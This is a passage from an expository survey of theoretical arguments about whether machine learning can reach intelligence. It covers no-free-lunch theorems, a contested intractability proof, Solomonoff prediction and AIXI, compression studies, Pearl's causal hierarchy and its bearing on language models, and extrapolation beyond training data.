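A small example shows how most of the proof works. Suppose a doctor describes patients by three symptoms, each present or absent, giving eight kinds of patient. A learner sees the correct diagnosis, yes or no, for six kinds and has to predict the other two. Those two have four possible pairs of answers, all consistent with the data. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one case, so it averages one out of two, the same as guessing. A learner that predicts the opposite of every pattern it sees has the same average.

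This would be fatal for neural networks if the problems we care about were a random sample of all possible problems, but it would be fatal for people too, since the proof doesn't depend on the learner being a machine. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks have biases well suited to it, meaning tendencies to prefer some functions to others that fit the data equally well.

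Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter applied to environments, is one way to measure structure. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of 1,000 yes-or-no labels but fewer than 2⁹⁸¹ programs of at most 980 bits, so fewer than one list in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Nearly all the problems the theorem averages over are therefore noise, with no pattern to find. The labels people care about, such as which photographs contain a cat, do have patterns.

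The theorem still implies that good performance on new cases must come from a match between the learner's preferences and the world. Fitting the data well is not enough, because the contrarian learner also fits the six known cases perfectly.

### A claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious attempt to turn such limits into a case against AI. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by machine learning. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and so that machine intelligence is possible in principle. But they argue that finding the right program from data is intractable, meaning that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. If the work doubled with each extra bit, for example, a situation that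 took 300 bits to describe would require more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages no real engineer has. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour, free of errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, whose behaviour is appropriate to the situation slightly more often than chance. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, only with a probability that isn't negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their argument has five steps:

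1. Some program produces human behaviour.
2. Building human-like AI from data means solving AI-by-Learning.
3. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also provide a fast method for another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance.
4. There is no fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.
5. So there is no fast way to build human-like AI from data.

In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone gives us examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no answer. They promise that either some short, fast program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. We have to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different. Like most results of this type, his depends on a conjecture that nearly all experts accept, here that a famous group of hard problems has no fast randomised solution.

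Third, if Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, we could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the program it returned on fresh examples. We would answer that a perfect program exists if the returned program beat a coin toss, and that none exists otherwise. If we repeated this enough times, we would almost certainly be right.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that deviates substantially from human behaviour, however impressive it appears, and that rigorous testing will reveal the difference. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by modelling one capacity at a time, because a fast way to build the pieces and fit them together would also be a fast way to build the whole.

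*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap between the second and third steps. The examples in the second step come from human behaviour, but those in the third come from Perfect-vs-Chance and could be almost anything that a fast program can generate. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on those examples and so be no help with Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from every such source of examples, which building human-like AI doesn't require.

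Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to a different problem. Nothing in the proof depends on the examples being human behaviour, so they could be photographs and their labels instead. The same reasoning would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, though neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

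The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every function that a fast program can compute. Computer scientists have known this in outline since the 1980s. A good cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the output from examples. To apply the result to human behaviour, one would need to show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases. Problems that are hard in general often have easy instances. For example, deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula can be true is hard, but it is easy if each clause of the formula contains only two variables.

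Van Rooij and colleagues might reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic hash, so human behaviour includes the worst cases. Guerzhoy considers this reply and doubts it. People have limited working memory and would need pen and paper for such a calculation. If the data include their written working, the learning problem may become much easier. The training data might also contain a program for the algorithm. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the task is impossible, but for an uninteresting reason.

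Another difficulty for any repair is that real learners have biases. The first networks to succeed on ImageNet had a design suited to images, applying the same small feature detector at every point in the picture. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to rule out every design that might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, but he acknowledges that it leaves open whether such a design exists.

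Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face a harder task than Dr. Ingenia's, so they must have at least as much difficulty as she does. But there is no proof that her task is easier overall. Giving her perfect data makes it easier, while allowing the examples to come from almost any source makes it harder.

The journal that published the original argument also published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest still hold the claim and rely on it again in a later article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*.

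In his more recent paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures that use language is intractable, and a physical process on Earth produced them, then either something extremely unlikely happened or the conjecture behind the intractability claim is false. That doesn't follow, because intractability describes how the work grows as problems get larger without limit, and evolution had to solve only one problem of fixed size. Evolution could have succeeded by luck, or the problem could have been manageable at that size. The same point weakens the original argument, though, because engineers don't have to solve problems of unlimited size either.

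### Solomonoff's predictor

Other theorems point in the opposite direction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a way of predicting sequences that uses every possible program. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. As *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) sets it out, the probability of a string of bits x is the sum of these weights over all programs whose output begins with x:

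P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

To predict the next bit, we compare the programs that fit all the bits so far. Suppose only two fit, one 3 bits long that continues with 0 and one 5 bits long that continues with 1. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so we give 0 a probability of 80%.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence without any randomness, and the predictor always chooses the more probable bit. The predictor then makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence continues. At the start, the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1, because the programs use a code in which none is the beginning of another. Each time the predictor is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong bit drop out, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2^(−m). The true program never drops out and its weight is 2^(−1000),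 so m can be at most 1,000.

Solomonoff proved a more general bound 14 years after his original proposal, as *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts. It covers sources that include chance, provided that a computer could calculate their probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the predicted probability of a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over the whole endless sequence, satisfies

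total squared error ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(μ)

where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source μ. For a source of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. On average, then, fewer than 35,000 predictions can be wrong by 0.1 or more, and the rest of an infinite sequence must be better than that. The predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones. Marcus Hutter extended such results from bits to any finite alphabet in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, so they apply to a vocabulary of tokens as well.

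A learner can avoid the limits of the no-free-lunch theorems by assuming that its data come from a source a computer could imitate. Solomonoff's predictor eventually does well on any such source, though it does badly on noise, as every predictor does. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes this assumption about the world as very weak.

Solomonoff's method is also closely related to regression. We can treat each program as a model that assigns probabilities to the data. Its weight given the data is 2^−(length + loss), where loss is cross-entropy and both are measured in bits. A 100-bit program with a loss of 500 has a total of 600, and a 300-bit program with a loss of 200 has a total of 500, so the second has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the first. Ordinary regression selects a function with low loss from one family, whereas Solomonoff's predictor averages over every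 computable model, with a penalty for complexity. So fitting models to past data does not in itself limit how well a system can predict.

The bound is weaker for complicated sources. If a source's shortest program had 10¹⁵ bits, the total error could be in the hundreds of trillions, and the guarantee would be useless over a human lifetime. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, which makes no difference in the long run but can matter a lot early on.

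### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's method predicts what will happen but doesn't decide what to do. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter extended it to an agent, called AIXI, that acts and receives rewards. AIXI considers every program that could be its environment, drops those that don't fit what has happened so far, and gives the shorter remaining programs more weight, as before. For each action it could take, it works out the possible observations and rewards, then its own best next action after each of them, and so on up to some horizon. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

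Suppose two programs remain, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. One action earns 1 under the first program and 0 under the second, while another earns 0.5 under both. If this is the last step, AIXI takes the first action, which has an expected reward of 0.8. With more steps to come, it might choose an action that earns less but reveals which program describes its environment.

No agent can score higher than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. This is true almost by construction, because the definition adds up rewards with the same weights that AIXI uses to choose its actions. But the result still implies that, with unlimited computation, prediction and planning together would be enough for the highest possible score, without a separate faculty of insight or creativity.

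AIXI has a weaker guarantee than Solomonoff's predictor, however. The predictor observes the next bit whatever it predicted, so it can use the data to correct its mistakes, but an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. If AIXI's initial weights favour a world in which pressing a certain button ends all reward, it may never press the button and so never get evidence to the contrary. Those weights depend on the choice of programming language, so a poor choice could permanently impair the agent's performance.

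The greater obstacle is that nobody can build either system. To calculate P(x), we would need to know which programs eventually produce x. Some programs run forever without producing another bit, and Turing's theorem rules out any general method for identifying them. If we keep running more programs for longer and add the weight of each one that produces x, the total will approach P(x), but we can never tell how close it is.

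Hutter also described a computable version of AIXI, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most time t per step. Its own running time per step is roughly t × 2^l. If l is only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, that is about 10³⁰¹ times t. Practical intelligence must find good models without searching through all of them, and the theorems about AIXI don't show how to do that, which a critic can reasonably call the hard part.

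A real system could still come close to Solomonoff's predictor on the kinds of data that matter. How much worse its predictions are depends partly on how we measure error. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which concerns learned approximations to the ideal, gives a simple example in which a source produces either an endless run of 1s, with probability 3/4, or an endless run of 0s. Only the first symbol is uncertain, and the ideal mixture assigns probability 3/4 to its being 1. The mixture's expected cross-entropy loss is 0.81 bits, while an approximation that assigns 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit. The extra 0.19 bits is exactly the divergence between the two predictions, a standard measure of how far apart they are.

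This relation does not hold for a different measure, the squared Hellinger error. The best first prediction is then 9/10, so the ideal mixture is not the best choice, and a tiny departure from it can add far more error than its divergence. For example, a divergence of one millionth can add over 200 times as much error. Language models train on cross-entropy, for which the relation does hold. But nobody can compute the ideal predictor, so nobody knows how far a given language model is from it.

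### Compression and measured ability

Researchers can't measure how far a model is from the ideal, but they can check whether models that predict better are also more capable. The natural measure of prediction is the number of bits a model needs per character of text, as in Mahoney's proposed test.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports such a comparison for a range of language models. As a stand-in for intelligence, the researchers used average scores on benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. They measured compression on text from outside the benchmarks. The relationship between the two was close to linear, with better compressors scoring higher.

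For computer code, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), a later study, found a curve instead of a line. The researchers tested many openly available code models on tasks in several programming languages and measured compression on GitHub code that the models had not seen. Before testing, they gave the models a little extra training so that differences in how well each handled the question format would not distort the scores. Ability followed the logarithm of the bits per character, so going from 0.8 bits to 0.4 raises the score by as much as going from 0.4 to 0.2. A short stretch of this curve looks almost straight, so researchers who test a narrow range of models could easily mistake it for a line.

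Both studies are evidence that better fitting improves more than the surface of a model's text, since otherwise there would be little reason for mathematics scores to rise with it. But the studies compare models that differ in many ways, and a model with more parameters and training data will usually be better at both compression and tests. The correlation doesn't show that a model that compressed better for another reason, such as storing more names and dates, would also reason better. It also doesn't show how far the relation continues beyond the models in the sample. Finally, it concerns pretrained models, and later reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

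## Whether learning from correlations can give knowledge of causes

A model that predicts well can still be a bad guide to action. A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. A forecaster needs only the correlation between needle and storm, but that correlation alone doesn't show what pushing the needle would do. Pearl objects that curve fitting yields only correlations, and that no analysis of them, however skilled, can produce knowledge of causes.

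### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, which he elsewhere calls the ladder of causation:

- *Seeing.* What does a symptom tell me about a disease? The answer has the form P(y | x), the probability of y among cases in which x happens to occur.
- *Doing.* If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? The answer has the form P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone makes x happen.
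- *Imagining.* Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? To answer, we need the probability that the headache would have continued without the aspirin, given that I took it and the headache stopped.

Pearl's favourite example is a firing squad. A captain may give a signal, two riflemen fire if and only if he does, and one shot is enough to kill the prisoner. A structural causal model expresses such a story as a list of assignments, one for each thing the story explains:

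- rifleman 1 fires ← signal
- rifleman 2 fires ← signal
- prisoner dies ← rifleman 1 fires or rifleman 2 fires

The arrows work like assignments in a computer program, where the value on the right sets the variable on the left and never the reverse. The signal is a background variable, meaning that its causes lie outside the model.

Anyone who sees rifleman 1 fire can infer that the captain signalled, and so that rifleman 2 fired too. Now suppose that rifleman 1 decides to fire regardless of what the captain does. We replace his line with "rifleman 1 fires ← yes" and leave the other lines unchanged. The prisoner dies, but we can no longer infer anything about rifleman 2 from rifleman 1's shot.

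Answering a question about what would have happened takes three steps. Suppose the prisoner is dead and we want to know whether he would have lived if rifleman 1 had held his fire. First, we infer from the death that the captain signalled. Second, we replace rifleman 1's line in the model with "no". Third, we run the model again with the signal still in place. Rifleman 2 fires, so the prisoner would have died anyway.

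Pearl told the podcast host Alex Molak in *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence* that he met this kind of question at school. His teacher described a dispute over smallpox in nineteenth-century France, where vaccination was killing more people than the disease and some wanted to ban it. A hypothetical example shows why a ban would be a mistake. Suppose 95,000 of 100,000 children are vaccinated. If the vaccine kills one child in 1,000 and smallpox kills one unvaccinated child in 100, 95 children will die from vaccination and 50 from smallpox. Without any vaccination, about 1,000 would die. The case for vaccination cannot rest on observed deaths alone, because it requires comparing them with the deaths that would have occurred without the vaccine.

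In 2018 Pearl put deep learning on the bottom level, seeing, next to textbook curve fitting. Some researchers had objected that deep learning tries to avoid fitting the data too closely, whereas curve fitting aims for the closest fit. Pearl answered that the choice of objective makes no difference, because a system that optimises any property of its observations, with no reference to the world beyond them, stays on the level of seeing.

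### Two models with the same data

His reason is easiest to understand with two variables, X and Y, that can each be 0 or 1. In model A, X is a fair coin and Y copies it with probability 0.9. In model B, Y is the fair coin and X copies it with probability 0.9. Both models give the same probabilities for every combination:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

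Now someone intervenes to set X to 1. In model A, Y copies X as before, so Y is 1 with probability 0.9. In model B, Y is a coin flip that X does not affect, so Y is 1 with probability 0.5.

A neural network trained to predict Y from X will learn the same function whether its data come from model A or model B. When X is 1, it will give Y = 1 a probability of 0.9, and its cross-entropy loss will be about 0.47 bits per case, the lowest possible. Its best guess about Y will be correct in about 90% of new records from either model. But if its user takes 0.9 to be the probability that Y = 1 after someone sets X to 1, the user will be right in A and wrong in B.

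Other models also fit, such as one in which a hidden coin determines X completely and Y with probability 0.9. In that model, setting X would have no effect on Y. Records showing that X always came before Y would rule out model B but not the hidden coin, since one event can precede another without causing it, as a barometer's fall precedes a storm.

The data narrow the answer a little. X was already 1 in half of the cases, and setting it to 1 would change nothing there, so these cases contribute 0.45 to the probability that Y is 1. In the other half, we don't know what setting X to 1 would do, so those cases could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. The probability therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95. More records would let us estimate these two limits more precisely, but would not bring them closer together.

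### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that the example is typical. Its causal hierarchy theorem states that data from one level almost never determine the answers to questions at a higher level.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains exactly what "almost never" means. The higher level "collapses" to the lower one for a causal model if every other model that agrees with it about everything at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. The theorem is that the models for which this happens have measure zero. A model picked at random would have zero probability of being one of them, but such models can still exist, just as a dart can land on an exact point that it had zero probability of hitting.

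*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out that observations never determine the effects of interventions unless we add assumptions. Even a complete lack of correlation doesn't show that an intervention would have no effect. A good thermostat turns up the heating whenever the weather gets colder, so the indoor temperature stays constant while the heating varies. Records of the two would show no correlation, and they would look the same if the radiators did nothing and the house never lost any heat.

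Knowing the effects of an intervention is generally not enough to work out what would have happened to a particular person without it. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case but not in the second, and the trial gives the same figures in both. One exception is when chance plays no part and everyone responds in the same way, because the trial then shows how each patient would respond with and without the drug.

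The theorem limits what any learner can establish from the data. As Bareinboim and colleagues note, extra computing time, memory or data make no difference. A statistician with the records of X and Y would face the same limit as a neural network, and so would Solomonoff's ideal predictor. David Hume raised a similar difficulty about human beings in the eighteenth century.

Building the causal model out of neural networks doesn't solve the problem either. One network could compute Y from X and random noise, as in model A, and another could compute X from Y, as in model B. Both would fit the records perfectly. *Neural Causal Abstractions* extends the theorem to simplified models, such as a model of an economy that leaves out individual shoppers. A simplified model can match the full one on all observations and still be wrong about the effects of interventions.

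### What assumptions can add

Scientists draw causal conclusions from observations by combining the data with assumptions about what causes what. Pearl developed much of the mathematics for doing this.

In a hypothetical hospital, half of the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
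|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 30% |
| Mild | 90% | 70% |
| All, as recorded | 58% | 62% |
| All, after adjustment | 70% | 50% |

The drug seems to help both groups, yet patients who take it recover less often overall, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. If severity is the only thing that affects both treatment and recovery, the remedy is to average over all the patients in the hospital and not just those who received the drug:

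P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Here z is the severity, and Σ sums over severe and mild cases. This gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.7 with the drug and 0.5 without it. A neural network can estimate the probabilities on the right-hand side, and Pearl says deep learning excels at this.

The assumption has to come from outside the records, because the same records would also fit an explanation in which the drug itself makes mild illnesses severe and no other factor is at work. The figures of 58% and 62% would then be the true effects, and the doctors should stop prescribing the drug. Anyone who knows that the doctors judged severity before giving the drug can rule this explanation out.

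Recording more variables sometimes lets us learn more about causes from observations, even with weaker assumptions. Pearl complains that until a few decades ago, scientists could not write an equation for the fact that mud does not cause rain. Yet this fact can be learned from records. Suppose a gardener hoses the lawn without regard to the weather, and both hosing and rain are correlated with mud. If mud caused rain, hosing would cause rain by making mud, and it would rain more often on hosing days. If the records show no such pattern, mud doesn't cause rain. This reasoning assumes that nothing exactly cancels out the pattern, as a thermostat cancels out the weather's effect on indoor temperature.

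Changes in circumstances provide another clue about causes. Suppose the coin in model A becomes biased, so that X is 1 with probability 0.8. Y still copies X, so Y is still 1 in 90% of the cases where X is 1. But X is now 1 in about 97% of the cases where Y is 1, up from 90%. To explain the new records, both the coin and the copying would have to change in model B, while only the coin has to change in model A. Pearl makes a similar point about car repair in a 2026 interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*. When a new model of car has one part in a different place, a diagnostic system organised by causes needs only one correction. Data from many settings therefore contain evidence about causes that data from a single setting lack, as long as we assume that few mechanisms change at once.

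A commenter on *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind*, a LessWrong post, argues that if Solomonoff's predictor observed the whole physical world in enough detail, it would come to favour programs that simulate the laws of physics, and that such programs could also compute what would have happened under other conditions. This is plausible, but it assumes a preference for short programs, and no real data set is nearly that complete.

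### Learning passively about interventions

Pearl also had to assume that neural networks have only observations to learn from in order to get from the theorem to a limit on them. This may be true of a network trained on hospital records, but it isn't true of a language model.

Suppose the records of X and Y come from an experimenter's logbook, which also shows whether X arose by itself or the experimenter set it. On ten occasions the experimenter set X to 1, regardless of anything else that might affect Y, and Y was 1 nine times. This result is about 40 times as likely under model A as under model B. A network trained only on the logbook can learn the difference by ordinary regression. It estimates the probability that Y is 1 given that someone set X to 1, which is what P(y | do(x)) means.

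So a learner can passively receive data about interventions. Human writing is full of such data, since people describe experiments, give instructions, report what happened when they followed them, and argue about what would have happened otherwise. This is consistent with the theorem, because the information comes from the higher levels.

Pearl accepted the point when he told Dana Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that ChatGPT had made him "reconsider my proof" that observational studies cannot answer causal questions. He had not allowed for text that itself contains causal information. Asked whether AI programs were still at the first level, he said that this had changed and that the restrictions of the ladder no longer held. By 2026 he was putting it differently, telling The Peterman Post that language models do not violate the restrictions because they take in accounts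 of the world from doctors and other authors who have already interpreted the data. The second version is more accurate, since his 2018 paper had said that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that language models have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that his theory of causal models is still valuable. They also think it is still worth giving machines a separate engine for causal inference. The word "refuted" applies better to Pearl's forecast than to his mathematics. In 2018 he told Quanta Magazine that the first step, perhaps ten years away, would be for people to program models of reality into machines. Language models instead learned from causal descriptions that people had written for one another.

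Pearl still doesn't give language models much credit for this. He told Molak that copying a person's model of the world is different from learning one from data. He thinks that when a question doesn't match anything people have written, a language model mixes people's causal models into a "salad of associations" by a process nobody understands.

The objection can't rest only on the knowledge being second-hand. Hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer has studied smokers, and Pearl himself told Mackenzie that people can learn a lot about causes from books. The harder question is whether a language model can apply what it has read to new cases.

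Some evidence suggests that passive learners can acquire methods as well as facts. Molak cites work by Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind, who argues that models can learn active causal strategies from passive data and has shown this at least in simple cases. For example, suppose a network has read thousands of logbooks, each about a different pair of variables, in which an experimenter sets one variable, watches the other, and draws a conclusion. The network could learn this routine and then use it to find out how two variables are related when no logbook covers that pair.

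### Learning by acting

A network trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to rely on other people's experiments, because its data include the results of its own interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore place reinforcement learning at the level of doing and ordinary learning from examples at the level of seeing.

Pearl puts learning by trial and error at "level one and three-fourths" of his ladder of causation. He told Mackenzie that a chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but it cannot infer anything about a third move it has not tried. It also cannot work out the effect of doing two things together from their separate effects.

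His claim about untried moves is too strong when applied to programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which constantly chose good moves in positions it had never seen. The network could judge a new position by the features it shared with old ones. But the program also looked ahead using the rules of Go, which its programmers had supplied. Those rules are a perfect causal model of the game, since they specify what any move will do to the board. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that a fitted network can be part of a system that handles new interventions, but weaker evidence that the network can handle them alone.

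Pearl is right that the effects of single interventions don't determine the effect of combining them. Suppose 40% of patients recover without treatment and 60% recover with either of two drugs alone. If the drugs work independently, well over 60% might recover with both. If the drugs react with each other, recovery could fall to 20%. But human researchers have the same problem, and they solve it by using what they know about chemistry or by running another trial, which a program that can act can also do.

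Good decisions under intervention can also be evidence that an agent has causal knowledge. Suppose an agent can buy a ticket that pays one dollar if Y is 1. When X turns up as 1 by itself, the ticket is worth 90 cents in both model A and model B. When someone has set X to 1, it is worth 90 cents in A and 50 cents in B. An agent that always offers the right price must therefore offer different prices in A and B after someone sets X to 1, and an observer could tell from those offers which model described the agent's world. The agent might store only two prices, so this doesn't prove that it has an elaborate model. But with many possible interventions, an agent that only stored prices would need an impractically large table, as Block's lookup machine does.

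Language models that use tools are in a similar position. A model that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message has carried out an intervention and observed its effect. This gives it evidence about that program that no amount of earlier text could provide. Whether it draws the right conclusion depends on what it learned in training.

### Reciting causes and reasoning about them

A language model that has read that smoking causes cancer can answer "Does smoking cause cancer?" without any causal reasoning. Zečević and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Causal Parrots* that this explains language models' correct answers to causal questions in general. They describe a kind of causal model whose variables are themselves facts about causes, such as the fact that altitude affects temperature. These facts are correlated with one another in human writing, so a language model can learn the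 correlations and give correct causal answers only by reciting. They concluded from tests that the models of the time were weak even at reciting causal facts.

Pearl's own experiments support the same conclusion. He asked ChatGPT what would have happened if rifleman 1 had not fired. Its first response was a warning that shooting people is dangerous. After several more prompts, it gave an answer he graded A+, explaining that rifleman 2's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway and that philosophers call this overdetermination. By then, however, Pearl had stated the assumptions from which the answer follows, including some already clear from the story. The puzzle also comes from *The Book of Why*, his 2018 book with Mackenzie, so ChatGPT's training data may have included discussions of it. Pearl added that he would have to start prompting from scratch if he asked about inoculations in a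 problem with the same causal structure.

These were informal trials of early systems, and one person's conversations are not a measurement. Researchers have since made the tests more systematic, mainly by constructing questions that a model cannot answer from memory:

- *CLadder* contains 10,000 questions that its designers generated from causal graphs. They wanted to know whether language models can follow the formal rules of causal inference, and not just whether they have causal common sense. A question like the hospital example would suit this purpose. Someone who compares the raw recovery rates will say that the drug does harm, and someone who adjusts for severity will say that it helps.
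- Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets*, test models on all three of Pearl's levels, with some questions that agree with common sense and others that contradict it. If a question stipulates a world in which umbrellas cause rain, for example, a model that recites what it has read will get it wrong.
- Another method is to replace familiar things with bare letters, such as "X causes Y".

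Molak reported in 2024 that language models did much worse with letters than with everyday objects. This is evidence that they relied partly on what they had read about those objects. But Molak observed that people also find letters harder, so a lower score doesn't rule out some ability to reason. A parrot in Zečević's sense should do no better than guessing without the familiar content. Pearl responded that the models had the "baby world" of everyday objects under control.

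The results from 2023 and 2024 concern much weaker models than those of 2026. They show that some language models recited causal claims without being able to reason reliably about causes, but not that all networks trained on text must be like this. Parts of the task have also become easier for reasons unrelated to understanding. The adjustment formula is in textbooks on the subject, and a model that can write out its working or run code can apply it without doing all the arithmetic in one step.

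This makes it harder to say what recitation is. A student who has memorised the adjustment formula and applies it correctly to a new hospital is doing more than reciting, even though every step came from a book. The student could still choose the wrong assumptions, such as treating severity as a cause of treatment when it is an effect. A good test therefore has to leave some of the choice of assumptions to the model. If the question states every assumption, as Pearl's final prompts did, the model only has to do the calculation.

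Pearl has proposed a more demanding test. He told The Peterman Post that he would give the machine raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, let it run some experiments, and see whether it could work as an automated scientist. He thinks a language model would fail without access to articles from the internet. Allowing experiments makes the test fair because, by the causal hierarchy theorem, no scientist, human or artificial, could work out the causes from observational data alone.

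But taking away the articles can mean two things. It can mean that the machine must never have read anything, which excludes language models by definition and most human scientists as well. Or it can mean that the machine may have a general education but must study a subject nobody has written about. A language model could pass or fail this second test, and passing would be strong evidence against the parrot hypothesis, since the model would have no text on the subject to recite.

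Still, Pearl thinks language models could be useful for building intelligent machines. He regards them as very good at the first level, working out probabilities from a limited sample. He sees no obstacle to general intelligence if someone combines this ability with his mathematics of interventions and counterfactuals. When his interviewer suggested that robots might carry out random experiments and feed the results back into a language model, Pearl agreed that this could supply some of what is missing. He would expect such a machine to be dangerous, because people would be part of the surroundings it might try to control.

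## Whether a fitted curve can reach beyond its data

A machine that passed Pearl's test would have to work on a subject that nobody had written about. Many critics think that a fitted function must fail there, for a reason that has nothing to do with causes:

1. A fitted function is reliable only near the data that produced it.
2. Intelligence shows in how a system handles problems far from anything it has met.
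3. So fitting a function to data is not enough for intelligence.

The first premise can be seen in the single-input ReLU network that closely approximates x² between 0 and 1 using ten straight pieces. The network has no kinks beyond 1, so its last piece continues with a slope of 1.9. At x = 3 the network gives 4.8, while x² is 9.

In this example, "near" means "between 0 and 1". The word is much harder to define for a photograph, a sentence or a conjecture about prime numbers, and the argument depends on the definition.

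### Copying a number

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has pressed this objection since the 1990s. In his best-known demonstration, he trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The network copied new even numbers correctly, but when given an odd number such as 1111 (fifteen), it typically output 1110 (fourteen).

The arithmetic of gradient descent explains why. Suppose each output digit is a weighted sum of the input digits. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error times the weight's input. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input is always 0 during training and its weights keep their starting values, which are usually close to 0. The correct last output is also always 0, so training drives the other weights for that digit towards 0 as well, and never connects the last input to the last output. A hidden layer doesn't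 help, because training still only adjusts the weights leading to the last output to produce 0.

But 1111 differs by one digit from 1110, which may have been in the network's training data. If we measure nearness by the number of digits that differ, the first premise is wrong in this case.

"Copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" fit the training data equally well. People prefer the first rule, and a network that applies one shared weight to every digit learns it too, because the first three digits set the weight to 1 and the network then uses that weight for the fourth. Image networks also share weights across positions. Marcus's demonstration is therefore a sound objection to one design, and it illustrates the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems that success on new cases depends on how well the learner's built-in biases suit the problem.

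### What counts as near

With one input, a prediction is interpolation if the input lies between the smallest and largest values in the training data, and extrapolation otherwise. A lenient way to extend this definition to many inputs is to require only that each input lie within its own range. With 1,000 training examples, a new value falls within the range of one input with probability 999/1,001, or 99.8%. If there are 784 independent inputs, the probability that all of them fall within range is only about 21%. The pixels of a real image are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly ordinary new cases can fall outside the range of the data as the number of inputs grows.

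Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun used a stricter definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). They counted a prediction as interpolation only if the new input is a weighted average of training examples, with no negative weights. The inputs that meet this condition form the convex hull, the region inside a skin stretched tightly around the training points. For data that follow a bell curve in every direction, a known theorem implies that making interpolation likely takes about 2^(d/2)/d examples, where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion. Balestriero and his colleagues also found that new images from standard collections almost never lie inside the hull of the training images. Networks classify such images well, so they can be reliable outside the hull.

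In the second edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2021), Chollet argues that natural data occupy a small, smooth surface within the space of all possible inputs. Averaging two handwritten 3s pixel by pixel gives a blurred double image, but moving along the surface gradually turns one 3 into the other, passing only through recognisable 3s. He thinks deep learning succeeds by interpolating along such surfaces rather than through the full input space, and that this is also why it copes badly with situations unlike its training data.

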